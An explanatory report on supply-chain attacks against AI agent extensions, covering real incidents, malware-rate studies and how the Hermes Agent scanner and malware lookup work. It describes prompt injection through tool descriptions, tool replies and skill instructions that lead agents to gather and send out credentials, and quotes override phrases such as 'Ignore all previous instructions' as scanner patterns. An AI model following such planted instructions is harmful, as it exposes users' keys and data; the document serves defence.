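# Supply-chain attacks on AI agent extensions: scanning before installation, trust tiers and limits on environment variables

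## What an AI agent installs and how an installed package can attack it

An AI agent is a language model run in a program that lets it call tools, run commands and read files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers with text, an agent carries out tasks. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that plan, edit and run code on a developer's machine, often without asking permission for steps considered low-risk. Agents gain abilities when their users install packages. *Package* here means anything third-party that a user installs for an agent: a skill, an MCP server, a plugin, or a library that one of these depends on.

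In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts something malicious into a package that the victim willingly installs, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's machine. Attackers have used this method against npm and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python code, since before AI agents existed. Some of the packages that people now install for agents come from those same two sources.

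### The parts, in one small example

An AI agent on a laptop might be extended with a connection to GitHub, where programmers keep code and discuss faults in it, and a skill that formats documents in a company's house style. The application that runs the agent is called the host. Examples of hosts are Claude Code, Claude Desktop, the editor Visual Studio Code, and Hermes Agent from the AI company Nous Research. The Hermes Agent documentation describes installation in enough detail to serve as an example.

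The GitHub connection is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside programs and data. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), its main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month in July. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure is not the number of users, but the standard is clearly widely used. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "open an issue". According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs, and the host combines the tools of all connected servers into one list for the model.

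In Nous Research's example, the user adds the GitHub server by entering a command (`npx`), the name of an npm package, and a GitHub access token as an environment variable (a named text value that a process holds). `npx` downloads the package if it isn't already on the machine, then runs it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specification, the host launches the server as a child process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, so it is called a stdio server. A server can also run on someone else's machine, and the host then reaches it over HTTP.

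The formatting skill is simpler. Agent Skills describes the open format that Anthropic first developed, in which a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file holds a name, a description and instructions, and the folder may also contain scripts. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the whole file and follows the instructions, running any scripts they call for.

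Users find both kinds of package through a registry, a public service from which people download packages. npm and PyPI hold code, and ClawHub offers skills. The official MCP Registry is an exception because it holds no code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores metadata that points to packages elsewhere, checks that the publisher owns the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, and leaves security scanning to the package registries and downstream marketplaces. A listing there is therefore evidence of who published a server but not of what the server does. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, worry that users will mistake a listing for vetting.

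### Four entry routes

The easiest attack is to publish a package with a lookalike name that a hurried user will take for the official one. Errico and colleagues found two packages on PyPI, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, when Slack had no official MCP server. They note that the command for installing an unofficial package looks exactly like the command for an official one, though they do not accuse either package of anything malicious.

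A publisher can also turn malicious after a period of honest service, which security writers call a rug pull. The early releases work as they should, people install and recommend them, and a later release adds harmful behavior. This happened in September 2025 with an unofficial server for the email service Postmark. Checking the publisher's record helps little, because the attacker has been building a good one.

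An honest publisher can lose control of its account. Someone who steals a maintainer's password or publishing token can release a new version under the package's real name and benefit from its reputation. A user who checks the name and publisher will find nothing wrong. An attacker might instead gain write access to the source code. Red Hat, a software company, warns that anyone who can modify the code of an MCP component can compromise its users.

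The last route is a poisoned library deeper in the dependency tree. The GitHub server needs libraries, those libraries need others, and the installer fetches them all. Malicious code in any of them runs with the rest, even if neither the user nor the server's author has heard of that library. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points to gateway libraries, which pass an application's requests on to different model providers. If a release of such a library is compromised, every request passes through the compromised code. Skills can have dependencies too, because their instructions may tell the agent to install a library before it starts work.

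No single check covers all four. Rereading a package's name catches only lookalikes. Staying on an old version protects against a later rug pull or account hijacking, but it doesn't help if the package was malicious from its first version.

### When a package can act

A package can run code during installation, before the user has used it. npm lets a package declare scripts for the installer to run, and a Python package built from source can run its own build code. Errico and colleagues stress that this code has the user's full permissions. Copying a skill folder does not by itself run any code.

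A package's next opportunity to attack comes when it is loaded. Some packages run code inside the agent's own process. In Hermes, an event hook is a Python handler that responds to chosen events, but the body of the file runs as soon as the host imports it, before any event has occurred. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* states that there is no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach) and no prompt at first use, and that safe mode does not skip these files. An MCP server runs outside the agent's process, so its equivalent opportunity comes when the server starts. The stdio specification recommends that the host restart a server that exits unexpectedly, and each restart runs the start-up code again.

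The model then reads the package's text, and an attack at this stage needs no code. Once the host has requested a server's list of tools, the tool descriptions go into the model's context, the text it works from, so the server can influence the agent before anyone calls a tool. Errico and colleagues give the example of a description that contains an instruction to "verify permissions" first by reading a file of cloud credentials and sending it to a diagnostic tool. Many hosts do not show these descriptions to the user by default. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. The formatting skill exposes the agent to it twice, when the model reads the description at start-up and when it reads the full text on the first matching task, which may be weeks after installation.

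When the agent then calls a tool, a malicious server can attack in two ways. Its code can misuse whatever the agent passes to it in ways the tool's description doesn't mention, such as copying an email to an extra address. The server can also put instructions in its reply, which goes back into the model's context. Errico and colleagues built a demonstration server with a useful tool for looking up documentation and another for sending feedback. The feedback tool's reply began with an ordinary acknowledgement, followed by a claim that company policy required the agent to collect configuration files and settings and submit them through the same tool.

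An update brings in new contents, so it carries the same risks as the original installation. The `npx` entry for the GitHub server names no version, so a later start can run a release that nobody has reviewed. Hermes fetches a changed copy of an installed skill when the user runs its update command. Nous Research's *Skills System* notes that skills stored inside a code repository can also change each time the user pulls new code, so Hermes rescans them. A running server can change its tools without any download by notifying the host, which normally responds by requesting the new list. The programmer Simon Willison relayed a warning in April 2025 that a user could approve a harmless-looking tool on the first day and, within a week, it could be sending API keys to an attacker.

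### What differs from an ordinary library

Most of these attacks will be familiar to people who have used npm for years, but they may not expect a package to do harm through plain English instructions. A formatting skill might tell the agent to append the contents of a settings file to every document "for reference". The skill needs no malicious code because the agent already has the tools to follow that instruction. *SkillGate* (Yang et al.) notes that scanners built for source code miss such text. It also contrasts a library, which runs only when called, with a skill, which shapes the agent's behaviour as soon as its text enters the context. This contrast understates the risk from libraries, because install scripts can run code during installation.

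Malicious code takes effect whenever the machine runs it, whereas a malicious sentence works only if the model follows it, which varies with the model, the host and how closely the user is watching. But the sentence is much harder for a reviewer to recognise, since "read the configuration before you begin" is a normal line in an honest skill.

The package also inherits a great deal of access. Malicious libraries were already a serious threat before agents existed, because an ordinary program runs with its user's permissions. But an agent is also logged in to several services at once, runs commands, and can use what it finds in one place to act in another. Although the formatting skill has no GitHub token, the agent that reads it can call the GitHub server's tools, so a malicious instruction in the skill can make the agent access private code through a server that is not itself malicious.

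Local servers have more access than they need. The GitHub server, for example, needs its token and a network connection, but without confinement it can also reach the documents folder, the browser's cookies and the keys to a cloud account. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the execution of any command with the host's privileges as a risk. Errico and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts ran servers without a sandbox by default. Their employers sell security and MCP products, but the official guidance also recommends sandboxing. Defaults change, so it is worth checking the host in use. They also wrote that people think they are connecting their agent to Slack when they are running untrusted code with their own credentials, which seems right.

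### Where a package runs

Skill text lives in the model's context. It has no process of its own, and whatever it achieves, it achieves through the agent's tools. (A script in the skill's folder is another matter: the agent starts it as a command, and it runs with whatever the agent's terminal permits.)

Plugin code runs inside the agent's process, so the host cannot withhold that process's secrets from it. In Hermes, this process is the gateway, which runs the agent's sessions. Hook code has the same access as the gateway, including to the credentials already loaded there. Nous Research places a plugin's commands in the same process as its hooks and tools.

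A stdio server runs in a child process, so the host can choose which environment variables to pass to it and can start it inside a container. This isolation is weak by default, because the child process runs under the same user account as the host and can open the same files. Even strict confinement of the server's code doesn't keep its descriptions and replies out of the model's context.

The differences decide which controls are worth the effort for which package:

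| Control | Skill text | Plugin code | stdio server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the files before installation | Yes, though intent is hard to judge from prose | Yes | Yes, if the scan includes dependencies |
| Fixing the version | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for text that the server produces while running |
| Asking the user before the agent acts | Yes | No, the code can act without a tool call | For tool calls, not for start-up code |
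| Choosing the server's environment variables | No | No | Yes |
| Confining the server alone | No | No | Yes |
| Confining the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server starts inside the same enclosure |

Remote servers fit none of the three columns. Their code is never downloaded to the user's machine, so the user cannot scan it or pin its version, but their descriptions and replies still reach the model like those of any other extension.

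### The order of the steps

The sequence for a safe installation follows from the moments at which a package can act.

1. Scan the package before installing it, because an install script can do its damage before anyone has read a report.
2. Interpret the result. Scanners flag honest packages and miss malicious ones.
3. Apply a trust tier, a level that depends on where the package came from and decides how strictly to treat the scanner's verdict.
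4. Fix the exact version. The verdict holds only for the files that the scanner examined.
5. For an MCP server, choose which environment variables it receives. The GitHub server needs its own token, and has no use for the password to the company database.
6. Confine what is left: the files, network addresses and accounts that the package could still reach if every earlier step had failed.

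## Attacks on record and how common malicious packages are

### Three MCP servers on npm

The npm package `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, turned malicious in September 2025. Koi, the security company that exposed it, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it on npm under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer, including password resets and invoices.

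Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour, and Koi's researchers then read the code. The publisher had looked trustworthy, with a real name and a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer did not reply and deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding mail.

Nobody knows how much mail the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation. Koi admits that this is guesswork, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

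Users who had pinned the server to version 1.0.15 were safe from this attack. Limiting the server's environment variables would not have stopped the theft, because the server needed its Postmark token to work and the theft required no other secret. A rule that let the server connect only to Postmark would also have failed, because Postmark itself delivered the blind copies.

In November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, infected Postman's official MCP server. Postman makes tools for testing APIs and is unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws and malware in open-source packages, lists versions 2.4.10, 2.4.11 and 2.4.12 as infected. Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, reported the first two on 24 November, and Google's open-source security team added the third within a day.

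The worm steals tokens and other credentials and publishes them on GitHub. It then adds itself to the npm packages that the victim owns, which is presumably how it reached Postman's. It also installs a GitHub action, an automated job attached to a code repository, to persist there, and it may destroy the victim's home directory. Since the package was genuine, the best protection was again pinning an older version. Passing the server fewer environment variables might have left the worm less to steal, but the worm needs only file access to delete a home directory.

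In June 2026, a lookalike npm package appeared under the name `mcp-server-postgres`, which resembles the scoped name of the official MCP server for the Postgres database. A scoped name begins with a prefix that only its publisher can use, such as `@postman/`, but anyone can register an unscoped name that isn't taken. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) describes an install script that sent the computer's name, the working directory and a few software details to an outside address.

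The script took no passwords or keys, and its author called the package a "canary" for research into people who run the wrong `npx` command. Amazon Inspector still classed it as an attack, which seems fair, since nobody who installed it had agreed to take part. The entry also carries a standing GitHub warning to treat the computer as fully compromised and replace every secret on it. That advice goes well beyond what this code did, but a hostile author could have used the same script to collect keys.

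### The ClawHub campaigns

In early 2026 attackers turned to skills, particularly on ClawHub. ClawHub serves users of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers with access to the command line, files and network. In *From Automation to Infection* (2026), the malware-scanning service VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub user. The skills posed as tools for tasks such as following markets and analysing social media.

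One of them, called "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its setup instructions told the user to download a program from elsewhere and run it. The program was a trojan on Windows and a variant of Atomic Stealer on macOS, which collects passwords, browser cookies, stored logins and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal caught the skill with a language model that reads the whole folder, starting with SKILL.md, and summarises what the skill would do.

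Thailand's computer emergency team described more than 230 such skills in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*. The skills directed users to a fake companion program called AuthTool, and the malware behind it also looked for API keys, SSH keys and cloud credentials. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov reviewed all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026). Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The three reports very likely overlap, so adding their counts together would probably count some skills more than once.

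ThaiCERT reports that OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they received too many submissions to review. The problem continued after February. In November, Pogorelec (2026) relayed a new count from the security company Acronis in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

These attacks worked only if the user or the agent ran the downloaded program. An agent that must ask before running a command gives the user a last chance to refuse, but a user who already believes the program is a required setup step may well approve the command.

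Other attackers put fake extensions on GitHub and relied on catalogues to list them. The security vendor Island counted more than 800 repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Island's *AgentBaiting: How 800 Fake AI Skills and MCP Servers Delivered Malware* reports that they appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. The repositories delivered a program that steals credentials and active login sessions. Island's figure of 14 million downloads covers the whole operation of about 7,600 repositories, most of which did not pose as AI extensions.

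### Clones that stayed clean at first

On 6 August 2026 Zenity (2026), a security company, announced at the Black Hat conference that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the hosting company Vercel. Attackers cloned real skills under lookalike names and left the copies harmless while their installation counts grew. Later they added instructions telling agents to search for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database logins.

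One family of clones passed 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this figure counts total downloads and is a poor measure of the number of victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but users still have to delete their own copies.

This attack worked like the Postmark attack but used plain-language instructions instead of code. A scan in a clone's first weeks would have found a harmless skill. Zenity found the skills by running them in a contained environment and watching what the agent did. On the same day, it launched a free service that does this, so it had a rival method to promote when it criticized static scanning.

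### Counting malicious skills

People often repeat that a quarter of all skills are vulnerable and one in twenty is probably malicious. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) credits these figures to the chipmaker NVIDIA. They match an earlier academic paper, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gives 26.1% and 5.2%.

The researchers collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that gather skills from public repositories. After removing duplicates, near-empty files and dead links, they analysed 31,132. Their tool searched the files for suspicious patterns, then had a language model judge the skills that matched. It flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. About half of those had only minor faults, such as asking for more permissions than they needed or naming a library without specifying an exact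 version.

The 5.2% is the share of skills with at least one pattern that the researchers had rated as high severity in advance. Nobody judged the intent of each skill. The high-severity patterns include downloading and running a script from the web, which legitimate installers also do, and reading stored credentials, which a deployment tool may need to do. When the researchers examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. If only about a quarter of the highest-risk skills look deliberately malicious, 5.2% is much too high as an estimate of malware. The researchers ask readers to treat the 26.1% as skills that warrant review.

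Some of the same researchers then tried to count malicious skills directly in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026, then used a pattern search and a language model that read the instructions to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container that held fake API and SSH keys, and recorded its network traffic, system calls and file changes. Of the candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. Most of the other suspicious skills were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers.

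A single actor made 54% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills from a template, changing the brand it impersonated each time. SKILL.md files, rather than scripts, contained 84% of the harmful elements. The registries removed 147 of the skills within 30 days of the researchers' report.

The 157 confirmed attacks are a minimum, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, there were about 80 more attacks. Another 93% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The researchers do not report how many of these were harmful, and the true total depends heavily on that number.

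The security company Snyk examined ClawHub at the height of the campaigns. In *Technical Report* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills and manually confirmed 76 as malicious. Eight of these were still available when they published on 5 February. They did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so this count is also a minimum. They counted a republished copy as a separate skill if it had a new name or author.

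The antivirus company ESET reported a big rise in malicious skills in July, according to Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026). Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* gives ESET's rate as one malicious skill in 300. Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* lists more than 3,000 malicious skills and over 25,000 suspicious ones among almost 900,000, and the malicious count matches that rate.

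The highest figure comes from Bitdefender, another antivirus company, which classed about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in February 2026 as malicious. Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* reports that one user accounted for 199 of the fake skills.

| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two aggregators, December 2025 | Any weakness that the tool flagged | 26.1% |
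| Liu, Wang and colleagues | The same | A pattern rated high severity | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same aggregators, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour when run, then manual review | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub, February 2026 | Manual confirmation of some flagged skills | 1.9% |
| Koi, in Tech Newsday | All 2,857 on ClawHub, February 2026 | Koi's own audit | 11.9% |
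| Bitdefender, in Hackread | OpenClaw skills, February 2026 | Bitdefender's own analysis | About 17% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | Almost 900,000, to May 2026 | ESET's own classification | About 0.33% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap comes from counting different things. A vulnerable skill has a fault that an attacker could exploit, though its author may be honest, whereas a malicious skill is itself the attack. "26% vulnerable" does not mean "26% dangerous to install", because it includes skills by careless authors, who far outnumber criminals.

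Flagged skills are also easily mistaken for confirmed ones. Snyk's scanner reported critical issues in 534 skills and issues at other levels in 1,467, while people confirmed 76 as malicious. The title of Snyk's blog post on the research, as listed in a later paper's references, includes the phrase "1467 malicious payloads". The same title gives 36% as the share of skills with prompt injection, but the technical report detected it in 2.6% of skills on ClawHub. When a source gives an alarming percentage, it helps to look for the number of skills that a person checked.

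The measured rate of malicious skills depends just as much on the choice of marketplace. In February 2026, attackers were uploading skills to ClawHub in bulk, and a few accounts can dominate such a count. If the 335 skills of the ClawHavoc campaign are excluded, six of the remaining 2,522 skills in Koi's audit were malicious, or 0.24%. For the 157 confirmed cases, excluding the largest actor cuts the rate by more than half, to about 0.07%. So the share of malicious skills in a registry mostly depends on whether a mass uploader is active there and how quickly the operators respond.

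The rate of malicious skills also varies with the number scanned. Paubox reports that the number of malicious skills grew from around 600 to more than 3,000 between March and May 2026, while the number of skills scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000. The count rose fivefold, but the rate fell from 1% to a third of a percent.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) refers to an analysis of 35,878 skills that people had submitted. The sample is large, but people have more reason to submit a file that worries them, so its share of malicious skills may be well above the share in a registry.

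The best-supported estimates are that between about one in 600 and one in 300 skills on large aggregators are malicious, and the true rate may be higher. On ClawHub during the campaigns, it was perhaps one in eight. But people don't choose skills at random, and Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh in February, which suggests that well-known skills are safer. Snyk's researchers also warn that attackers can inflate download counts, and the clones that Zenity later found on skills.sh had many downloads.

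All these counts are for skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study of MCP servers in which 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description.

### Skills that depend on other packages

Every count above treats a skill as a self-contained folder, but many skills rely on something outside it. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how many do. They retrieved 1,434,046 skills from a snapshot of skillsmp.com taken on 6 June 2026. Their tool searches each skill's metadata, instructions and scripts for signs that it needs another skill, a software library or an outside service such as an MCP server. It then traces the dependencies of the skills and libraries it finds. On 500 skills that two researchers annotated by hand, the tool found 98% of the direct dependencies, and 92% of what it reported was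 correct.

More than a third of the skills (36.6%) had at least one direct dependency. Outside services were the most common kind, at 22.3%, followed by libraries at 15.5% and other skills at 8.9%. Only 1.4% of skills had a metadata field that could declare dependencies, so a user usually has to work them out from the skill's prose. Names don't reliably identify a skill either, since nearly 59% of skills shared a name with at least one other, and the contents almost always differed.

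Someone who reads only the skill they are installing can miss most of the third-party code it brings in. A skill called `windows-95-web-designer` names no libraries, but it relies on three other skills that together bring in 1,754. That is an extreme case, and the median skill with dependencies has only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. But 22% of the skills with dependencies acquired libraries only through other skills, and more than 70% of the links between skills and npm or PyPI libraries were inherited this way.

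There is less evidence that known malware spreads along these links. Jia and colleagues found 194 skills that matched or depended on a skill already reported as malicious, and 26 of them, or 13.4%, were exposed only through a dependency. That is 26 of 1.43 million skills, although the paper's text describes it as 13.4% of skills, which would be about 190,000. Their broader searches for dangerous patterns flagged thousands of skills, mostly through dependencies, but these matches are unconfirmed, like those behind the 26.1% figure.

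Libraries are a more serious concern. Attackers have compromised a release of axios, a JavaScript library, and 3,413 skills in the study carried axios, all but 68 of them through a dependency. These skills do not necessarily carry the compromised release, but the inherited installation commands often name no version, so they fetch whatever the registry or the local machine supplies that day. The count also includes optional dependencies, so some of these libraries may never reach a user's machine.

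Old malicious packages can also remain available as copies or be referenced by other skills. The researchers found `clawhub1`, one of the malicious skills from the ClawHub campaigns, in an unrelated GitHub repository, where other skills could depend on it. They also found a skill that still referred to `postmark-mcp` about nine months after Koi exposed it. Other skills in the same repository relied on that skill without naming `postmark-mcp` themselves.

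## Scanning a package before it is installed

Hermes Agent, the Nous Research host used as an example earlier, scans the skills that users install from outside sources. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through a terminal or messaging app, and can write new skills for itself. Its catalogue combines skills.sh, ClawHub, GitHub repositories and several smaller sources, and held about 90,000 skills by mid-2026. The install command and scanner are open source, so anyone can check what a scan covers. The code described here dates from July 2026.

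### From download to installed skill

A user types `hermes skills install` and a name. The full identifier, such as `openai/skills/k8s`, is safer than a short name because so many skills share one. The command then works through these steps, which come from its source file, *Skills Hub CLI*:

1. Hermes fetches the skill's files. According to Nous Research, an installation from GitHub or a plain web address takes SKILL.md and the supporting files that SKILL.md refers to, and leaves out everything else in the repository.
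2. Hermes writes the files to a quarantine folder, apart from the skills that the agent loads. It stops if a file's path is invalid.
3. The scanner, Skills Guard, examines the quarantined files and prints its findings, the most severe first, each with a file name and line number.
4. An install policy combines the scanner's verdict with the trust tier of the source, then allows or refuses the installation.
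5. After a refusal, Hermes deletes the quarantined copy and logs the number of findings. Otherwise it shows what it knows about the skill's origin, advises the user to review the files even after a scan, and asks for confirmation. The default answer is no.
6. Hermes moves the folder into place and records the source, trust tier, verdict and content hash in a lock file and a log. The content hash is a short string computed from the files, and it changes if any of them changes.

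Nothing in the skill runs during these steps.

Some installations get less scrutiny. The `--force` option, meant for skills the user has already reviewed, overrides a caution verdict and skips the confirmation question. The update command reinstalls changed skills with `--force`, so a new version with a caution verdict can replace the old one without confirmation. Skills the agent writes for itself are not scanned unless the user turns on a setting.

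MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026), an outside review of the same code, rates the install path as better than those of most agent tools but recommends a second look at the default for agent-written skills. MolTrust sells an identity service for agents, which is more reason to doubt the review's criticism of the trust tiers than its account of the scan, which matches the code.

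### How Skills Guard reaches a verdict

*Skills Guard* does pattern scanning with about 120 regular expressions, which are templates for text. For example, `rm\s+-rf\s+/` matches `rm`, `-rf` and a slash, separated by whitespace. It matches the command that deletes everything on a Unix machine, but also `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes one temporary folder. Each expression has a fixed category and severity, and matching ignores case.

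| Category | Example of text that matches | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | A `curl` command containing a variable with KEY or TOKEN in its name | Critical |
| Exfiltration | The folder `~/.ssh`, where SSH keys are stored | High |
| Injection | "Ignore all previous instructions" | Critical |
| Destructive commands | `rm -rf /` | Critical |
| Persistence | `crontab`, which schedules recurring jobs | Medium |
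| Obfuscation | A command that decodes base64 text and passes it to another program | High |
| Supply chain | A download passed straight to the shell | Critical |
| Supply chain | `pip install` without a version number | Medium |

Other categories cover network connections, running other programs, reaching outside the skill's folder, gaining administrator rights, mining cryptocurrency, and keys the author left in the files.

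The scanner checks every line of 23 types of text file against every expression. These types include Markdown, Python, shell scripts, JavaScript and common configuration formats. It does not search other types, but it reports any file with one of 12 extensions, mostly those of compiled programs and installers such as `.exe` and `.dmg`, as a critical finding. A link that points outside the skill's folder is also a critical finding. A total size above 1 MB is a high-severity finding, and more than 50 files or a single file above 256 KB is a medium-severity one.

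Skills Guard also looks for 17 invisible characters, such as the zero-width space. An attacker can use them to hide text from a human reviewer while the model still receives it. Skills Guard rates any of them as a high-severity finding, although some have legitimate uses. The zero-width joiner, for instance, joins the parts of many compound emoji.

The verdict depends only on the most severe finding. A skill with any critical finding is rated dangerous. A skill with a high finding but no critical one is rated caution, and every other skill is rated safe. According to a comment at the top of the source file, any finding blocks a skill from an ordinary third-party source, but the code does not do this. A skill that clones a repository, installs a library without a version number and schedules a recurring job gets three medium findings and is rated safe. The findings are therefore worth reading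 even when the verdict is safe.

Ordinary documentation can set off the rules too. The sentence "You are now ready to deploy" matches a high-severity pattern meant to catch attempts to give the model a new role. Any mention of AGENTS.md, a file in which many projects keep instructions for coding agents, is rated critical. The maintainers have made exceptions for some harmless cases, including reading an ordinary setting from the environment and setup guides that show users how to write their own keys into a local file.

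### A harmless weather skill, line by line

Suppose a third-party skill gets the forecast from a web service that requires an API key. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to run `pip install requests` and then this script:

```python
import os, requests
city = "Oslo"
key = os.environ.get("WEATHER_API_KEY")
reply = requests.get("https://api.weather.example/today", params={"q": city, "key": key})
print(reply.json()["summary"])
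```

The first line loads two libraries and the second names a city. The third reads the user's key from an environment variable. The fourth sends the city and the key to the weather service, and the last prints the answer. Five rules match:

| Where | Rule | What the rule is for | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | `unpinned_pip_install` | Installing a library without a fixed version | Medium |
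| Line 3 | `python_os_environ` | Access to the environment variables | High |
| Line 3 | `python_environ_get_secret` | Reading a variable whose name suggests a secret | Critical |
| Line 4 | `env_exfil_requests` | A web request that contains a secret | Critical |
| Line 4 | `remote_fetch` | Fetching something from the web at run time | Medium |

Either critical finding is enough for a dangerous verdict, and Hermes will then refuse to install the skill from an ordinary third-party source, even with `--force`. But the skill's author has only used a standard feature of Hermes, which lets a skill declare the environment variables it needs, asks the user for the values and passes them to the skill's scripts. A script that uses this feature to call a web service will often look like the one above.

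Suppose a thief publishes the same five lines with a different server address on line 4. The same rules fire with the same severities. The scripts differ in who runs the server and whether it should receive the key, and a regular expression cannot detect either from the text. Lowering the severity of these rules would let through both the legitimate skill and the thief's copy.

The rules are also cruder than their names suggest. Skills Guard examines each line separately, so it does not check whether the value read on line 3 is the one sent on line 4. The rule `env_exfil_requests` matches any line with the letters "key", "token", "secret" or "password" somewhere after `requests.get(`, so a skill that looked up prices at `https://shop.example/keyboards` would get a critical finding for exfiltration.

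A person can settle the weather case in a few minutes by finding out who owns the address on line 4 and checking that the key belongs to that service, so the line numbers in the report are often more useful than the verdict.

### Looking a package up in a malware database

Hermes checks MCP servers with a database lookup instead of Skills Guard. The check, described in the source file *OSV malware check for MCP extension packages*, runs just before Hermes starts a server through `npx` or `uvx`, the equivalent of `npx` for PyPI packages. Hermes takes the package's name and any version number from the command and sends them to OSV, the public database that recorded the infected Postman server. If OSV returns a malware entry, which has an identifier beginning with MAL, Hermes refuses to start the server. It ignores entries for ordinary security flaws. The lookup is free and typically takes about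 300 milliseconds.

This lookup does not require guessing what code is for, so it should rarely block an honest package. The weather skill's use of a key would not matter. But the lookup catches only packages that someone has already reported. OSV's *MAL-2026-5478* (2026) covers `mcp-server-git`, an npm package with a plausible name for an agent's Git server. Amazon Inspector reported it on 12 June 2026. A user who installed the package before the OSV entry appeared would have got no warning from the lookup.

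The result depends on whether the host's configuration names a version. If it doesn't, Hermes looks up the package as a whole, and a malware entry for any release should be enough to block it. Postman's official server would therefore be blocked if configured without a version, because of its three infected releases, but would pass if pinned to a clean release.

The check also lets a server start if the query fails or takes too long. It skips any server that the host starts with a command the check isn't programmed to handle, such as `node` or `docker`.

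A larger gap is that Hermes looks up only the server's own package, not its dependencies. The first package may contain very little. OSV's *MAL-2026-4237* (2026) describes the npm package `deploy-guard-check` as a thin dropper, whose install script fetched and ran the current release of a second package. A lookup is more useful when it covers every package in the dependency tree.

The Python installer uv can optionally check every package in a project's lockfile, the file that records the exact versions to install. If a package has a malware entry, uv stops before any of the malicious code can run. Users turn the check on by setting `UV_MALWARE_CHECK=1`. Astral, the company behind uv, still describes the check as a preview.

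Even packages that PyPI has withdrawn are worth checking. Astral notes that PyPI usually removes a malicious release from its index but leaves the file in storage. A lockfile can point straight to that file, and the package then installs normally. Astral also warns that malware usually goes undetected for a while after publication, and it recommends waiting before adopting new releases.

### Following the code

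Other scanners analyse the structure of code. They parse a script into a syntax tree, in which a function call is distinct from a comment containing the same words. Hermes has an optional check of this kind for Python, described in *AST-level deep audit for skill Python files*. It flags code that chooses at run time which modules to load or which attributes to use, because a reviewer can't easily see from the text what such code will do. The command `hermes skills audit --deep` runs the check on skills that are already installed, and the findings do not affect the verdict. According to the source file, every flagged pattern has legitimate uses. The file also quotes Hermes's security policy, which describes heuristics like those in Skills Guard as "useful — not boundaries".

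Data-flow analysis follows a value through the program, for example from an environment variable to a web request. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, a comparison of two open-source tools, lists this method for both Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Cisco's tool follows values through Python code and through chains of shell commands.

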